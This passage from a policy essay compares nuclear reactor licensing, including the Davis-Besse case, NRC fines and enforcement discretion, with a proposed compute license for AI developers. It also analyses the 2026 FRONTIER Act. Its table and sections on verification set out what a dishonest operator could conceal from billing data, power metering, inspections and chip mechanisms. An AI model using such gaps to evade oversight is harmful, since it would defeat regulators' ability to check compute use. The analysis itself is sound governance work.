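The best-known enforcement case involves the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which operated for years with a leak that an LCO prohibited. The LCO sets a limit of zero for leaks through the metal of a pressurized-water reactor's pressure boundary. A reactor with such a leak must shut down, with no time allowed for repairs while it runs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
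| August 2001 | The NRC asks plants about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid, and wants the most vulnerable plants to inspect by December 31 |
| Late 2001 | The operator, FirstEnergy, argues for more time, and the NRC accepts a shutdown on February 16, 2002 |
| March 2002 | Workers find that leaking boric acid has eaten through more than 6 inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel liner |
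| May 2003 | The NRC gives the finding its most serious rating, red |
| March 2004 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |
| April 21, 2005 | The NRC proposes a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever |
| Third quarter of 2005 | FirstEnergy pays |
| January 2006 | FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agrees to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution |

The violations included operating with the leak and giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about earlier inspections. Juries later convicted two former employees of misleading the agency.

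The plant's instruments measured leakage, but the total stayed well under a separate limit of 1 gallon per minute for leaks from unknown sources. Nobody could tell from those readings that some of the water was coming through the vessel's lid. The resident inspectors also missed the significance of other signs, such as rust and boric acid that kept clogging air filters. The regulator had full-time inspectors and a clear rule, but it took years to discover the breach and another three years to propose a fine.

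The fine was also small compared with the two-year outage, which cost the company roughly $600 million by most accounts. Fines in ordinary cases are far smaller. In 2024 the NRC took 73 escalated enforcement actions across all its programs. Fourteen of them proposed fines totaling $188,000, an average of about $13,400. The agency's stronger sanctions are orders that modify, suspend or revoke a license, according to its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. The NRC also negotiates, and in a case over falsified firearms maintenance records, it agreed to reduce the fine because the licensee promised wide-ranging corrective actions.

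Fines on that scale would not deter an AI developer. A fine outweighs the gain from a violation only if

fine > gain / probability of detection

If an unlawful training run is worth $500 million to a developer and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter it. Suspending the license may be more practical. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a suspension that idles 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, before counting lost business. It would also stop any violation still under way.

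### Lawful ways out of a limit

Sometimes following the specifications exactly would be a mistake. Reactor operators have three lawful ways to depart from them.

The first is a notice of enforcement discretion. If a plant is about to run out of time on an LCO, and shutting down would stress it with no safety benefit, the operator can ask the NRC not to enforce the limit for a short period. In July 2012, for example, a heat wave warmed the cooling pond at the Braidwood plant in Illinois past its temperature limit, and the NRC let the plant keep running. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, one aim of the procedure is to assess objectively the risk of operating with the LCO unmet. The notice does not excuse the cause of the problem, so the NRC can still penalize a plant for poor maintenance that led to its request.

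The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* has 16 entries for 2020 through 2025, or roughly one for every 35 years of reactor operation. There were 20 in 2003 alone. Only two entries since 2010 are marked as denials, although the list may leave out requests that operators dropped after an unpromising phone call.

The second, section 50.54(x), covers emergencies. An operator may take reasonable action that departs from the specifications if it is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and there is no obvious permitted action that would protect people equally well. A senior licensed operator must approve the action beforehand, and the plant must report it to the NRC afterwards.

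The third is a license amendment, which changes the rule itself. The NRC normally publishes the request and lets the public comment and ask for a hearing. It can move faster if a plant would otherwise have to shut down.

A compute license would need all three, but in different proportions. Enforcement discretion exists mainly because shutting down a reactor carries risks, whereas pausing a training run carries almost none. Discretion for training should therefore be rare, and most requests would probably concern services that the public depends on. Emergency departures might be more common than at reactors. For example, a company fighting off an intruder might need to give outside security experts access that its license normally forbids. Amendments would be the usual route for the compute ceiling, which has to change with the technology.

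### What a compute regulator could see

Existing AI rules mostly rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compared three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported compute or confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. A license regulator would have five main sources of evidence.

| Source | What it can prove | Maturity in 2026 | What a dishonest operator could conceal |
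|---|---|---|---|
| Operator records | What the operator claimed, and whether its records agree with one another | In use | Work missing from every record |
| Cloud billing data | The most chip-hours a customer can have used | Providers already hold the data | The purpose of a job, or links between accounts |
| Power metering | The most computing a site can have done | Energy meters are mature; detecting training from them is experimental | The size and type of a run |
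| On-site inspection | How many chips are present, and whether a safeguard works that day | Routine in other industries, but new for compute | Events between visits, and other sites |
| Chip-based reporting or limits | What a chip ran, or that it stayed within a cap | Some chips can sign statements about a job; compute caps need more research | Work on chips without the mechanism, or on chips whose mechanism has been defeated |

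#### Records and billing

Operator records are most useful when a regulator can compare them with something the operator does not control, such as a separate cloud provider's billing data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record evidence of all traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world, at the connection that traffic has to pass through. An inspector could later use this evidence to check the operator's account of what the cluster did. The method cannot reveal computers that the operator never declared.

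#### Power

Energy-meter readings are better evidence that an operator stayed under a compute ceiling than that it exceeded one. Suppose a chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 1 kilowatt, including cooling. At full speed, such chips would need about 83 gigawatt-hours to reach a ceiling of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A site that used 50 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have exceeded the ceiling on its own in that year, unless its chips were more efficient than the regulator assumed. A site that used 200 gigawatt-hours might have exceeded it, or the operator might have used the chips to answer users' questions.

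Finer measurements could help distinguish the two. The power swings of a large training run form a regular pattern that grows in proportion to the number of chips, *N*, while interference from the chips' separate power controllers should grow only as √*N*. The ratio of pattern to interference should therefore be about 100 times as high in a run on 10,000 chips as on one chip.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a detector based on this pattern, but used synthetic data because facility-wide measurements are proprietary. It estimated how much hiding the pattern would burden a developer using only a 30-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. The detector also can't measure the size of a training run, which is a serious gap for a license that permits small runs and forbids large ones.

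#### Inspection

An inspector can settle some questions on the spot by counting chips or by ordering a test of the mechanism that stops jobs. Catching an intermittent fault depends on the number of visits. If a safeguard is out of service 10 percent of the time and an inspector makes 12 unannounced visits a year, the chance of finding it out of service at least once is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent

A resident inspector who checked every day would almost certainly find a disabled safeguard, unless the operator could restore it while the inspector was at the gate. The inspector should therefore also read logs that the operator cannot alter.

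#### Chips

Of the five methods, only chip-based limits could prevent a violation instead of recording it. They are also the least ready, and they do not cover the millions of chips that companies bought before any such mechanism existed. A compute regulator could start by requiring signed statements from the chips that can already produce them, and assume that all other chips run at full speed.

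#### Undeclared sites

All of this evidence comes from facilities that the regulator knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that, as violations require less compute, finding hidden computing capacity is the first task to become intractable. The paper considers monitoring inside declared facilities sufficient, because an inspector who remains in doubt can have the power cut off.

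The research group Epoch AI has located facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Its search covered only large sites with a public profile, so a government with legal powers could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones.

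How much a hidden site matters depends on the compute ceiling. At 40 percent utilization, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 2.4 years to reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than 3 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft agreement. A national license with a high ceiling can therefore work even if inspectors miss some hidden sites, but enforcing a very low ceiling would require finding almost all of them, probably with the help of whistleblowers and chip sales records.

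### Precision in law and in evidence

Davis-Besse's limit of "no leakage" told the operator in advance what was forbidden. But a breach was hard for an inspector to prove, because the plant's instruments could not show where the water came from.

The scores below rate the three kinds of compute limit on both, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are judgments that assume a declared facility and the draft texts given earlier.

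| Limit | In law | In evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | 4: a developer can calculate a run's total from its plan | 3: chip counts and energy use give an upper bound, but a case near the ceiling depends on the developer's own data |
| Workload class | 2: size boundaries are clear, but "released" and "internal use" are open to argument | 1: different classes can look the same from outside |
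| Safeguard state | 4: the license states the test and the passing score | 4: an inspector can repeat the test and compare the logs |

The ceiling has no single fixed value in law, because counting methods applied in good faith give different results and because the value would change with each compute limits report. A developer that exceeds the ceiling threefold is easy to catch if its chips are recorded, but a 10 percent breach is harder to catch because the error in the count may be larger than the breach.

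Violations of workload-class limits are the hardest to prove because most boundaries between the classes depend on a workload's purpose. Proving purpose takes documents and interviews, which are slow to collect and easy to dispute.

Safeguard states score best, but their evidence score of 4 covers only whether the safeguard passed its tests. Proving that a monitor would have caught a capable adversary is much harder. A safeguard can also fail between tests, although the NRC's presumptions about late tests would help with that.

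Drafters can raise the evidence scores by making utilization records a license requirement. A regulator may be unable to prove that a run exceeded the ceiling, but it can easily prove that a month of utilization data is missing. If the license counts every chip as running at its peak rate for that month, the missing record may put the developer over the limit. But an honest company with a broken logging system could face the same result as a cheat, so the license should give it a short time to reconstruct the data from other sources.

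### Who could impose a compute license

The NRC's power to write operating limits into licenses comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires an applicant for a reactor operating license to state "technical specifications" and makes them part of the license. No US statute does the same for computing facilities.

Agencies have some related powers. The Commerce Department can license exports, and its remote-access rule of November 2026 extends to data centers that serve Chinese companies. President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports on large training runs. Neither power clearly covers an American company that trains a model for its own use in its own data center in the United States. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide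 questions of great economic and political significance, and a cap on AI training would very likely count as one. A compute license would therefore probably need its own statute.

Biometric Update reports that the 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. This requirement resembles a license to sell a model more than a license to operate a facility.

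#### The FRONTIER Act

The closest bill in 2026 is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties would apply to those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

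The bill has no operating license and no compute ceiling, but three of its parts resemble technical specifications.

- Large developers would have to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that meets minimum federal requirements. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A developer that promised to keep a monitor running would be bound by its promise. However, it could write the promise loosely, or change it and publish a justification up to 30 days later.
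- The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, with access to unredacted records at any time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
- The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed such a risk. The order could depend on the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures".

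The Secretary could use the third power to forbid a company from running a model internally unless its network isolation was working. The order would work much like an LCO for that model, but it would take effect only after the government had identified an imminent danger. An LCO applies from the day the facility opens.

A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such provisions. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

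Several details would cause trouble for a compute license. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even though a ceiling needs to fall as algorithms improve. The duty to report critical safety incidents covers stolen weights, loss of control and similar events, but not a safeguard that fails without causing harm, a kind of precursor that reactor reports are meant to catch. The definition of a frontier developer also refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered.

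The bill would also restrict other regulators. Its emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A standing license based on ordinary, long-term risk might fall outside that clause, but a company would argue otherwise in court. States could not require developers to get approval before training a model if the requirement related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this part is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. A state license for data centers that do not develop models themselves might still be allowed, since the ban protects developers.

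### Capacity, secrecy and selective enforcement

One objection is that no government could staff such a regulator. Even the NRC, with decades of experience, has trouble planning its workforce. In its September 2026 report *Nuclear Power*, GAO, Congress's audit office, called on the agency to improve how it assesses staffing needs as it prepares for a large increase in license applications. An AI regulator would have to hire from a field where companies pay far more than the government.

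The small number of facilities would make staffing easier. If 100 sites were large enough to need a license, two resident inspectors at each would come to 200 people, plus support staff. The regulator could charge licensees for the cost, as the NRC does. Inspectors who test safeguards and compare logs do not need the skills of a top AI researcher. The staff who review compute limits reports might, and the objection is strong in their case. Private verification organizations like those in the FRONTIER Act could supply some of the expertise, but the companies they inspect would also be their customers.

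Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for reactors. The NRC publishes most event reports, so other plants can learn from them and the public can see whether the agency acts. A report on a failed AI safeguard could expose a weakness to thieves or reveal an unreleased model. The regulator could publish the license condition, the length of the outage and the sanction, and withhold the technical details until the company has fixed the fault. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach to final emergency orders, which the Secretary would publish with redactions and the reasons for them. But it would exempt the verification organizations' reports from freedom-of-information requests altogether, so outsiders would have little evidence of whether the routine inspections worked.

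The last objection is that officials could use a license to punish companies they dislike. Complicated facilities always have something out of order, so an inspector who looks hard enough will usually find a violation. The risk is greater if only three or four companies hold licenses. The Commerce Department's action against two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly one company can lose its market.

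Detailed limits offer some protection, because a company that completes its required actions on time has a defense that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Public records of discretion help too. The NRC lists each notice of enforcement discretion by plant and date, so competitors and journalists can see who received relief. A compute regulator could do the same, and give written reasons whenever it treated two similar breaches differently. These measures work only if a company can challenge a decision quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the order would normally stay in force during the hearing.
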